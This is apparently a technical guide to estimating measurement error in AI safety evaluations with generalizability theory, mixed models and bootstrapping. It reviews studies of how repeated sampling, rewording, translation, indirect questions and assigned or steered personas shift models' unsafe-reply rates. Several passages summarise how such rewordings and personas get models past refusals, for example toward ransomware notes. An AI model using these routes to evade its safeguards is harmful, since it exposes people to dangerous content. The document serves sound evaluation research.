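The letters stand for hazard (h), language (l), base request (b), style (s), persona (p) and wording (w). The term μ(hl) is the average for one hazard in one language. It has no variance component because hazards and languages are fixed in this design. Every other term has a variance component, including interactions between a fixed facet and a random one.

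The main effect ν(s) is the shift a style causes across all requests. If hypothetical questions weaken the model's refusals mainly for fraud, the difference belongs to ν(hs), and if they weaken them only for one request about bank statements, it belongs to ν(bs). The term ν(wp) is specific to one pairing of wording and persona, which together make a complete prompt. The remainder, e, is the variation between replicates.

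The same model in lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, is:

```
unsafe ~ hazard * language +
  (1 | request) + (1 | style) + (1 | persona) +
  (1 | request:style) + (1 | request:persona) +
  (1 | request:language) + (1 | hazard:style) +
  (1 | hazard:persona) + (1 | style:persona) +
  (1 | style:language) + (1 | persona:language) +
  (1 | wording) + (1 | prompt)
```

Each bracketed term specifies one variance component. The data need one row per reply and a unique label for every request, wording and prompt. If "request 1" appears under both fraud and self-harm, the software will treat the two as the same request.

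When testing several models, the evaluator adds terms for the model and its interactions with the other facets. The formula above assumes that base requests vary equally within every hazard. Fitting each hazard separately avoids that assumption, but each estimate uses only eight requests.

The formula omits three-way interactions, so their variance mostly ends up in the terms for wording and prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses a similar model with two-way interactions. It tested some three-way terms and found them statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

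Stanford AIMS Lab recommends deciding which terms to keep by asking whether each one changes the conclusion. A term that lowers the reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 belongs in the model, but the evaluator can drop one that changes neither the reliability nor the ranking. An evaluator who runs a significance test has to adjust it because a variance cannot be negative. The usual p-value for a single component is about twice as large as it should be.

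### Restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation

The simple equations for mean squares require every cell to hold the same number of replies. The example pilot is unbalanced by design, since only a quarter of its base requests have second wordings and repeated replies. Blocked or missing replies would also make the cells unequal.

Maximum likelihood handles uneven data by searching for the variance components that make the observed labels most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates variances because it treats the averages as known, although they are estimated from the same data. For the three model averages in the invented table, this is like dividing the sum of squared differences by three, which gives 0.027, instead of by two, which gives the correct 0.040. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) avoids this problem by using only the differences that remain after removing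 the fixed averages. On a complete table with no negative estimates, REML matches the hand calculation, so lme4 would also give 0.0367, 0.0356 and 0.0133.

REML estimates of a variance component can't go below zero. When an estimate reaches zero, lme4 warns of a "singular" fit. This is common when a component is small, and it means the same thing as a negative estimate in the hand calculation.

Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each component, and updates it with the data. An evaluator might use a prior under which styles rarely shift the unsafe rate by more than 20 points. The evaluator can then put many draws from the updated distribution into the formulas for error variance to see how uncertain the standard error is. The prior strongly influences the results when a facet has few levels, so the analysis is worth repeating with a different prior.

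Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes full Bayesian estimation from empirical Bayes, which keeps only the best-supported value of each variance component. In its simulation, with one yes-or-no response per cell, the range of plausible values was wide, so reporting only the best-supported value would hide that uncertainty.

### Components estimated from few levels

The precision of a variance component's estimate depends mainly on how many levels of the facet the pilot includes, and much less on the number of replies. The table shows the best case, in which the pilot measures each level's effect without error and the effects follow a normal distribution.

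| Levels in the pilot | 95% interval for the true variance, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 to 1,018 |
| 3 | 0.27 to 39.5 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.3 |

Suppose a pilot with five styles gives a style component of 0.0004, which is a standard deviation of two percentage points. The true standard deviation could plausibly be from 1.2 to 5.7 points. With only two levels, the estimate is almost worthless. Gui advises caution about the task component because the study had only two writing tasks. The coefficients are also uncertain. In the small invented table, the 95% interval for Eρ² runs from 0.40 to almost 1.

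*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends at least 30 items, three prompt variants and five repetitions for usable estimates. In its simulations, using two variants biased the estimate of the prompt component by only 4% to 5%. This bias is an average over many simulated pilots, and the estimate from any one pilot can be much further off.

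The study compared a full run with a small pilot of 30 items and three prompt variants from a data set about political ideology. For pairwise comparisons, the error variance predicted from the pilot was within 5.8% of the full result. For ratings on a five-point scale, it was 25.5% too low because the pilot had estimated several small components as zero. The pilot ranked the components correctly in both cases, but standard errors predicted from a pilot of this size are only approximate.

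### Bootstrapping over the right unit

The bootstrap measures uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data already collected. The evaluator recalculates the unsafe rate or the variance components for each sample and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), written by the job-search company Indeed for evaluations in general, recommends resampling the inputs and keeping all the runs of each chosen input together.

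In a safety evaluation the equivalent unit is the base request. When a resample includes a request, it should include every wording, style, persona, language and reply that goes with it, for every model. Resampling the replies one by one would treat ten replies to the same request as if they came from ten separate requests. In an invented test with 24 requests and ten replies to each, the variance is 0.05 between requests and 0.04 between replies to the same request. Resampling requests gives a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, but resampling the 240 replies individually gives only 1.9.

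Gui's object of measurement in this analysis was the essay, so the bootstrap resampled whole essays 2,000 times. Scores were slightly less dependable for essays with the most varied vocabulary. Φ was 0.876 in the least varied group and 0.838 in the most varied, and the bootstrap interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.080.

Resampling requests does not measure the error due to styles if every resample contains the same styles. Resampling the styles too does not solve this when there are only a few. With two styles, half of the resamples would contain the same style twice and so show no variation between styles.

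A parametric bootstrap works better with few levels. The evaluator simulates new data sets from the fitted model, drawing new style effects each time, and refits the model to each one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that with only three prompt variants, intervals that treated the estimated components as exact contained the true value 80% to 90% of the time. A parametric bootstrap brought this back to about 95%.

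### Yes-or-no labels

Most safety labels have only two values, so their variance depends on their average. If a prompt has an unsafe rate of p, the variance of one reply's label is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. A safer model will therefore tend to have smaller variance components for every source, even if changes in style multiply its unsafe rate by the same factor as other models'.

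One approach is to treat the labels as ordinary numbers, as the calculations above do. This linear model gives components on the scale of the unsafe rate, so they can be used directly in the formulas for that rate's standard error. However, the model can predict impossible rates, such as −2%, when the true rate is close to zero.

The alternative is a generalized linear mixed model, the kind that NIST fitted to benchmark results. It works with the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, and cannot predict a rate below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a style doubles the odds of an unsafe reply to every request:

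| Unsafe rate in the plain style | Rate after doubling the odds | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |

This style effect is the same size for every request on the logit scale, but on the linear scale it is far larger for some requests than for others, so part of its variance moves into the interaction between style and request. Both descriptions are valid, but an interaction may reflect the choice of scale more than the model's behaviour.

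To estimate an average unsafe rate from a logit model, the evaluator has to convert each prediction to a rate before averaging. Two requests with unsafe rates of 1% and 50% have an average rate of 25.5%, but averaging their logits and converting back gives 9.1%. Cells with a rate of exactly zero have no finite logit, so the evaluator has to fit the model to the individual labels or to counts of unsafe replies.

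In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing considers the linear model adequate for rates between about 30% and 70%, and recommends a logit model as a check outside that range. He ran this check on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where accuracy was about 84%. Differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the average score in the linear model and 71.4% in the logit model. Terms involving the prompt accounted for 2.7% in the linear model and 6.1% in the logit model.

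Adding questions is the better choice on both scales. The size of the prompt effect is less certain, since its share more than doubled when the scale changed. The choice of scale may matter more for unsafe rates, which are often much closer to zero than MMLU's error rate of 16%. In Messing's safety data, where 94% of the labels were "safe", the logit model made the largest component larger but did not change the order of the main sources.

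Neither the linear model nor the bootstrap can estimate uncertainty when a model gives no unsafe replies. If all 200 replies are safe, every estimated variance component is zero, every resample is also entirely safe, and the standard error is zero. A common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit for the unsafe rate at 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 independent replies. Replies that share base requests count as fewer than 200 independent replies, so their limit should be higher. A Bayesian model can also give a sensible upper limit, but with no unsafe replies, that limit depends heavily on the prior.

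### Software

*GeneralizIT* (Smith, Kline and Kline, 2024) introduced a Python package for generalizability theory and compared it with existing programs. The table is based on that comparison, with lme4 added.

| Software | Platform | Accepts an uneven layout | Projects other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralizIT | Python | No | Yes |
| gtheory | R | Yes | Yes |
| lme4 | R | Yes | No, but the evaluator can put its components into the formulas |
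| G_String_MV | Own program | Yes | Yes |
| EduG | Own program | No | Yes |
| VARCOMP | SAS or SPSS | Yes | No |

GeneralizIT suits a complete table like the invented one above. As described in 2024, it does not accept missing data and handles nested designs only up to two facets, so it could not analyse the example pilot. lme4 can analyse the pilot, and it fits both linear and logit models. For Bayesian estimation, brms in R accepts nearly the same formulas as lme4, and PyMC and NumPyro are options in Python.

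Some newer R packages are made for AI evaluations. One of them, vitals, belongs to the tidyverse family of packages and turns evaluation results into data frames ready for modelling. *The Generalizability-Theory Core* is a guide to aiEvalR, which estimates variance components and then projects the reliability of other designs. In the guide's example, the task is the object of measurement and the model is one of the facets, so differences between models count as error. An evaluator who wants to compare models would have to make the model the object of measurement.

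### A share of one reply is not a share of the score's error

A source with a small share of the variance can still contribute substantially to the error of the score, because software usually reports the components of a single observation, before any averaging. Overlooking this is the most common mistake in reading a variance table.

This example uses invented variance components for one model in one hazard category, with an unsafe rate of about 10%. The test consists of 240 base requests, each sent once and all in the same style.

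| Source | Variance of one reply | Share | Divided by | Variance of the average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base request | 0.0300 | 33.2% | 240 | 0.000125 | 16.1% |
| Wording within request | 0.0200 | 22.1% | 240 | 0.000083 | 10.8% |
| Replicate | 0.0400 | 44.2% | 240 | 0.000167 | 21.5% |
| Style | 0.0004 | 0.4% | 1 | 0.000400 | 51.6% |
| Total | 0.0904 | 100% | – | 0.000775 | 100% |

Style accounts for 0.4% of the variance of one reply but 52% of the variance of the average, because averaging divides every other component by 240. The standard error of the unsafe rate is 2.8 points. An evaluator who dropped style from the model because of its 0.4% share would report 1.9 points.

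The shares in the last column depend on this test design as much as on the model. With 2,400 requests in one style, style would account for 91%.

Gui's published components show the same reversal in real data. For a single score, the residual makes up 49% of the error variance, and the interaction between candidate and task makes up 14%. When the components are put into the formulas for the full design, with two tasks and 24 scoring systems, the residual's share falls to 7% and the interaction's rises to 50%, because the design divides the residual by 48 but the interaction only by two.

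A source of variance can also look more important than it is for an average score. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate safety labels, variation between repeated judgements was one of the larger components of a single label's variance, but it contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. Its share fell because the analysis averaged over 141 items and many repeated judgements of each. Anyone comparing variance shares across studies therefore needs to know whether they refer to one reply or to an average, and how many levels of each facet were averaged.

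## How much phrasing and repeated sampling contribute

A safety verdict can change when a model receives the same prompt again or when the request is reworded. These two effects are separate variance components. In the studies so far, chance differences between replies add little error to an average unsafe rate. Rewording changes the verdict on many individual requests, often without moving the average much.

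### The same prompt, sent again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model replied to each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 replies. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

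Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies. A prompt counts even if only one reply differs, so this share rises with the number of replies. For example, a prompt with a 10% chance of an unsafe reply has a 41% chance of mixed labels in five replies and an 88% chance in 20. Many of the differences were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

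Larsen also measured how often a small sample of replies to a prompt gives the same label as the majority of all replies to that prompt. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Replies sampled per prompt | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All four temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

The last column uses the majority of 20 replies, and the others use the majority of five. The sampled replies count toward the majority they are compared with, so the measured agreement is somewhat higher than it would be against a fresh set of replies.

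Larsen concludes that single replies are unreliable and recommends at least three per prompt. This is sound advice for judging a particular prompt. An average unsafe rate is less affected, because unluckily unsafe replies to some prompts tend to cancel out luckily safe replies to others. Taking the majority label can make the average less accurate, since a prompt that draws unsafe replies 30% of the time will usually be recorded as safe. An evaluator who collects several replies per prompt should average their labels instead.

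Larsen's averages also put an upper limit on the replicate component. If partial compliance counts as unsafe, 3.2% of replies differed from the majority label for their prompt. The variance within prompts is therefore at most 0.032 × 0.968, or about 0.033 after correcting for having only 20 replies per prompt. The total variance of a label, averaged over the four models, was about 0.139, so replicates and temperature together account for at most 24% of it and differences between prompts for at least 76%. The standard error for the wider set of requests is about 1.3 percentage points with one reply to each of the 876 prompts, and would still be at least about 1.1 points with unlimited replies to the same prompts.

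The replicate component varies widely between kinds of request. Fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed for 89% of the 112 copyright requests, but for none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are approximate, but a single replicate component for the whole benchmark would clearly be wrong for both.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer prompts and many more repeats. It took 90 prompts from AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark with categories based on regulations and policies, and sent each one to four models 100 times at temperature 0. Broadwater argues that a test with three replies per prompt hides real differences. On a scale where 1 is safe, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 20B 0.989 with three replies per prompt. With 100, their failure rates were 19.5%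 and 7.8%.

More repeats cannot explain that contrast, because the expected average is the same for three replies as for 100. On the same scale, the labels from the 100-reply test would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. Gemma's drop from 0.978 is too large to be chance, so something else must have differed between the two tests, such as the scoring. Repeated sampling can identify prompts that fail occasionally. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports that for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 replies.

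### Temperature and other settings

Temperature can change the average unsafe rate, the variation between replies, or both. In Larsen's data, it mainly changed the variation. The share of prompts with mixed labels across five replies rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.0, but full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some replies at high temperature may be too incoherent to be harmful.

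Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same reply all five times for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The variation probably comes from small rounding differences in the hardware. The judge also added some noise, giving mixed labels to identical replies for nine of the 154 prompts on which Qwen's five replies matched.

Broadwater's results on temperature are less consistent. In a preliminary run, Gemma 3N's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1.0. In the main comparison, which stopped at 0.8, the rates for Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B stayed roughly level, and the rate for GPT-OSS fell from about 8% to about 3%. Broadwater also counts gibberish, and replies that avoid harm without explicitly refusing, as failures. Gibberish made up 6.1 of the 7.8 points for GPT-OSS at temperature 0, so most of the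 fall must have come from fewer incoherent replies. The companion paper concludes that differences between temperatures grow with more repeats, which is hard to reconcile with the level rates in the longer paper. The papers also give different numbers of prompts, 90 and about 225, for what appears to be the same experiment.

A setting that shifts the average score needs different treatment from replicate noise, because sampling more replies at one setting will never reveal the shift. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode off and then on, leaving the weights unchanged. Turning thinking on raised the unsafe rate of the final answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. Evaluators should fix such settings at the values used in deployment and report them with the score.

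### The same request in other words

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested phrasing separately from repeats. They took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and wrote each in five forms:

- the original English text
- a paraphrase, made by machine translation into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back
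- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with some of its noun phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question, written by the model DeepSeek-V3.

Five models received identical texts at temperature 0 and produced 9,250 replies in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled a reply unsafe if it contained practically useful harmful content. The table gives the percentage of replies labelled unsafe, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of requests that got a safe reply in their original form but an unsafe reply in at least one other form.

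| Form | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6 | 5.4 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 18.9 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrase | 7.3 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| Chinese | 13.5 | 6.2 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| Mixed Chinese and English | 7.3 | 4.3 | 15.1 | 6.5 | 19.2 | 10.5 |
| Indirect question | 8.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
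| Newly unsafe in another form | 9.2 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 8.2 |

Averaged over the models, the unsafe rate ranged from 7.9% to 12.5% across forms, and no form was the worst for every model. Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons, one between each rewritten form and the original for each model. Six were significant after correction for multiple tests. The only increase among them was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 requests became unsafe and two became safe.

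The last row shows much more change than the averages do. Between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe reply in their original form and an unsafe reply in another. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers sent each original prompt five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's wording nearly always differed between repeats, but no verdict changed for either model. The upper 95% limit on the share of requests that became unsafe when repeated was 1.0%, far below the 9.2% and 6.2% that became unsafe for these two models when reworded.

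### Why the average can stay steady while verdicts change

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 10 of 100 requests. When the requests are reworded, six of those 10 get safe replies and six others get unsafe ones. The unsafe rate is still 10%, but the verdict has changed for 12 requests. In generalizability theory terms, the main effect of phrasing is zero and the interaction between request and phrasing is substantial.

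Zhou and colleagues do not report variance components, but their unsafe rates are enough to set rough limits on them. For one model, the total variance of a label is p(1 − p), where p is the model's average unsafe rate over the five forms. The variance among the five rates is the main effect of form. The rest is split between requests and the interaction of request and form, in proportions that depend on how many forms of each request drew an unsafe reply.

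The published share of requests that were unsafe in at least one form narrows the possible range of the interaction. The interaction is smallest if each of those requests was unsafe in either one form or all five, and largest if they were all unsafe in the same number of forms. The table gives these limits as shares of the variance of a single label.

| Model | Requests unsafe in at least one form | Share due to form | Share due to request × form |
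|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.8% | 0.7% | 19% to 51% |
| GPT-4o | 12.4% | 0.2% | 24% to 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.5% | 0.2% | 11% to 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8% | 1.5% | 37% to 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.1% | 1.9% | 12% to 42% |

These shares are for the five forms in the study. The interaction column includes any chance differences between replies. For every model, the interaction is at least six times as large as the main effect, even at the lower limit.

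The interaction has little effect on an average over many requests because the changes in different requests largely cancel. For DeepSeek-V3, even the upper limit of the interaction adds only 1.2 percentage points to the standard error of an average over 370 requests in one form. The changes cancel less in small categories, so the same limit would add 3.4 points for a category with 50 requests.

Extra requests don't reduce the main effect of form, which is large for some models. DeepSeek's five rates have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, compared with 0.9 for GPT-4o. Most of DeepSeek's variation comes from its low rate for indirect questions, without which the standard deviation is 2.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average also changed, from 14.9% in the original form to between 6.5% and 7.8% in three of the others. The averages across models are steady partly because some models shift in opposite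 directions, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini do in Chinese.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will refuse one particular request therefore needs several wordings of that request. To estimate a category average, the evaluator can usually spread several styles over many requests, without writing every request in every style, once the pilot has measured the interaction between request and style.

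### Limits of the five-form study

Three of the four rewritten forms came from the same machine-translation tools, so the four are not independent. Two of them also contain Chinese, which mixes the effects of language and phrasing. The fourth, an indirect question, used a different method. On its own, it made between 1.1% and 4.6% of requests newly unsafe in the three models for which Zhou and colleagues report a figure. Phrasing therefore has an effect even without the translation tools, but a smaller one than the full set of forms suggests.

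Some requests also lost their harmful purpose when rewritten. The judge found that 92% to 94% of the translated and paraphrased versions kept it, but only 82% of the indirect questions did, which may partly explain their low unsafe rates. Excluding those that lost their purpose made little difference to the main result. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that were unsafe in at least one form fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

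One judge supplied all the main labels and also rated whether the request had kept its original purpose. A human annotator checked 185 of the replies and largely agreed with the judge's unsafe labels, with a Cohen's κ of 0.86 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o also judged 250 replies and agreed less closely, with a κ of 0.67. If a judge's errors depend on the form of the request, they would create an apparent interaction between request and form, and repeating the original wording would not reveal the problem.

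The repeats covered only two of the five models and left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most newly unsafe requests. Larsen found mixed labels for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0, though with three labels instead of two, smaller models and a noisier judge. The lack of changes in GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 is therefore weak evidence about other models and no evidence about higher temperatures. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may respond differently.

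The most important limit for generalizability theory is that the five forms are not a sample from any defined population. Zhou and colleagues calculate that three forms reveal, on average, 85% of the requests that all five together reveal as unsafe, but warn that this figure describes only their own set. The same caution applies to the variance shares above.

The researchers also rewrote 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive refusal. Between 6% and 18% of these prompts got an answer in their original form but a refusal in another form. Rewording seems to change decisions in both directions, although the harmless and harmful prompts were not matched by topic.

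### Small rewordings and changed requests

The size of a phrasing effect depends on what the researcher changes. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested small rewordings of prompts that two GPT-4-series models had refused. Overall refusal rates stayed above 94%, but about a third of the prompts had at least one rewording that the model did not refuse. Rewording changed the verdict much more often for requests for text, such as ransomware notes, than for requests for working malware, which the models refused in every version. This is again an interaction between request and wording. The one-third figure depends on how many rewordings each prompt received, so it isn't comparable with the 5% to 13% that Zhou and colleagues found.

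Models can also appear sensitive to wording when some versions of a prompt leave out a cue. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined how models respond when a user disputes their answer. It used five paraphrases of each type of objection, intended to be equivalent. One paraphrase led models to abandon their answer in 0.9% of cases, while three others did so in 25% to 30%. Those three had dropped an explicit request to reconsider or double-check.

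Many replies counted as abandonment were objections to the user's premise. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. A second round of grading classified 50% to 99% of the apparent abandonments as such objections, depending on the model. A variance analysis of the original labels would have shown a large wording component, caused mostly by faulty paraphrases and coarse labels.

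*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) covers more types of rewording, but it tests ability rather than safety. It alters the questions in several standard benchmarks without changing the correct answers. On multiple-choice questions, typing errors and similar changes to words lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by up to 6.5 percentage points, and paraphrases lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 the figures were 9.3 and 5.7. A safety test that uses only clean paraphrases could miss the effect of typing errors, although accuracy results don't show how large that effect would be for refusals.

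Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in each model's results into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. For some models, the variance between versions reached about half of the total. Because they ran each version only once, this variance combines the main effect of the change in phrasing, its interaction with the question, and chance, so they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of phrasing.

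### What a full estimate would require

A complete estimate for safety scores would separate the variance due to requests, wordings, their interaction, and repeated samples. Larsen and Broadwater repeated prompts without rewording them. Zhou and colleagues reworded requests but repeated only the original wording, and Latif and colleagues used one reply per prompt in their safety audit. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) decomposes safety scores, but its factors are the model under test, the model that conducts the test, and the judge, so variation from wording and repeated sampling would remain in the residual.

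In the AILuminate analysis in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, the prompt variants are wordings of the judge's instructions and the repeats are new judgements of the same reply, so it does not fill this gap. But the paper's MMLU analysis uses new replies from the models under test. Sending each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget for more questions and then more prompt variants. This agrees with the limit from Larsen's data, where most of the variance was also between prompts.

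The repeated block in the example pilot is a small version of the missing design. Until a study runs it on a large set of safety prompts at the deployment temperature, evaluators will have to estimate the phrasing and sampling components from their own pilots.

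## How much persona and language contribute

Assigning a persona to a model can greatly change its unsafe rate. The effect of language depends on the model and the request, and the least safe language differs between models. Researchers can easily mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of persona or language, because every persona and translation has its own wording.

### Two kinds of persona

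A user persona describes the person asking, for example when a message begins by stating that the writer is a nurse. An assigned persona describes the character the model should adopt. The company that deploys the model usually assigns it in a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation).

A user persona gives the model evidence about who will receive the information and why they want it, while an assigned persona changes the model's instructions. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate a separate variance component for each, rather than use one estimate for both.

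### Personas assigned to the model

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested 25 assigned personas on about 380 harmful prompts. Most of the personas combine high or low levels of personality traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. Several represent manipulative or callous characters, and one is neutral. The researchers set each persona in up to three ways:

- a description of about 50 words in the system prompt
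- the description plus five harmless example dialogues
- activation steering, which adds a vector for each trait to the model's internal activations as it generates a reply.

The variance table covers one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The variance between personas was about 80 times the variance between random seeds with the description alone, about 40 times with the added examples, and more than 1,000 times with steering.

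The design partly explains these ratios. The prompted tests ran at temperature 0 and each rate averages about 50 replies, so the rates could vary little between seeds. Steering was deterministic, so its seed variance was essentially zero. A test at a higher temperature would probably give smaller ratios.

The size of the differences between personas is more useful to an evaluator. The table gives the standard deviation between personas in percentage points, with the average unsafe rate in brackets. The Llama figures are the square roots of the published variances, and the Qwen figures come from the published rates for 24 personas.

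| Model | Description | Description and examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 (17.3%) | 5.4 (5.9%) | 23.3 (61.8%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.1 (25.2%) | 14.1 (22.5%) | 9.6 (9.4%) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 (28.9%) | 13.6 (23.0%) | 0.9 (3.5%) |

For Llama with the description alone, persona accounts for about 10% of the variance of a single label, whereas the main effect of phrasing in the five-form study was at most 1.9%. A test with one persona drawn at random from this set would have a standard error of at least 12 points, no matter how many base requests it used.

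That figure applies only to this set of personas, which includes many extreme characters. Companies rarely deploy a callous or manipulative assistant, and Llama's unsafe rate with the neutral persona was only 3.3%. If a product has one persona, the evaluator can test that persona and treat it as fixed.

The test should also set the persona the same way the product does. When Li and colleagues set personas with descriptions, the personas ranked similarly by unsafe rate across the four models they compared (correlations of 0.71 to 0.96). Steering changed the ranking on Llama. The unsafe rate of a highly conscientious and agreeable persona rose from 3.8% with a description to 81.8% with steering, while the rate for a persona with low conscientiousness fell from 41.4% to about 30%.

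Each persona had only one description, so its measured effect includes the effect of that description's wording. The Machiavellian and narcissistic personas have identical trait levels but different descriptions, and their unsafe rates on Qwen3.5 9B were 32.0% and 41.7%. The gap may come from the wording or from a real difference between the characters. A control on Llama raises a similar doubt, because unsafe rates still differed after neutral examples replaced the personas. The rate was 9.1% where they replaced the low-conscientiousness persona and 0.6% where they replaced the cooperative one. Li and colleagues suggest that the neutral examples still carried signals of personality.

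*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) compared high and low conscientiousness across changes in tone, sentence structure, closing text and random sampling. On most safety benchmarks, mean scores at the two levels differed by more than one within-level standard deviation (a Cohen's d above 1.0). If the two levels are equally common, a d of 1.0 means the trait accounts for 20% of the variance in benchmark scores. Those scores are averages over many questions, so the trait's share of the variance would be smaller for single replies.

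The effect of persona also depends on the model. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that most personas made refusals less common in Qwen and Ernie, while several made them more common in DeepSeek. The social group in the prompt strongly affected refusals in all four models studied. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 sociodemographic personas on 16 models, using three harmless classification tasks and nine paraphrases. Personas affected false refusals less in more capable models. This is a reason not to apply the Llama figures to current frontier models, although false refusals and unsafe replies are different outcomes.

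### Personas of the user

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) put four questions about giving up smoking to six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each question, the study changed only the user's introduction, using twelve personas that combined four ages with three levels of claimed expertise. Each model answered every combination of question and persona five times.

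All six models named prescription medications less often to 16-year-olds than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its replies to 16-year-olds and 88% of its replies to 40-year-olds. Five of the six models gave fewer medical facts to users who claimed expertise than to novices. Out of seven categories of medical fact, Claude Sonnet covered an average of 4.17 for novices and 2.74 for experts.

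Yousefi and colleagues don't attribute these gaps to age or expertise alone, because the personas also differ in occupation and smoking history. Each persona has only one introduction. The percentages measure how complete the health advice was, not how often it was unsafe.

Some of the variation between personas may also be correct. US guidelines do not recommend these medications for minors, so a model that names them equally often to everyone is not necessarily better. If the right answer depends on the persona, the evaluator should judge each persona's replies by a standard suited to that persona and report a separate rate for each. Treating the whole difference as measurement error would hide the part that is correct.

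### Separating persona from wording

A persona can affect a test through what it states about the user or through how the user writes. The effect of writing style is especially hard to separate from that of ordinary paraphrase. For example, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports a single "prompt variance" across 30 variants, made from three tones and ten persona wordings, which doesn't show how much of the variance comes from tone and how much from persona wording.

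*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) separated the contributions of persona and language in a study of how models decide consumer complaints against financial companies. The models chose whether each complaint deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. Because this isn't a harm benchmark, the percentages can't be used as estimates for a safety test, but a safety evaluator could copy the design.

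Priest took 1,000 complaints and instructed two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, to rewrite each one in the styles of 36 personas while preserving every fact. The personas combine age, place, education and social class. A third model, Jev, then gave a probability for each of the three remedies, listed in all six possible orders. This makes 432,000 combinations of complaint, persona, rewriter and order.

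The table splits the variance in the probability of a monetary remedy among versions of the same complaint.

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona effects that both rewriters' texts share | 1.6% |
| Differences between the two rewriters | 47% |
| Interaction of complaint, persona and rewriter | 39% |
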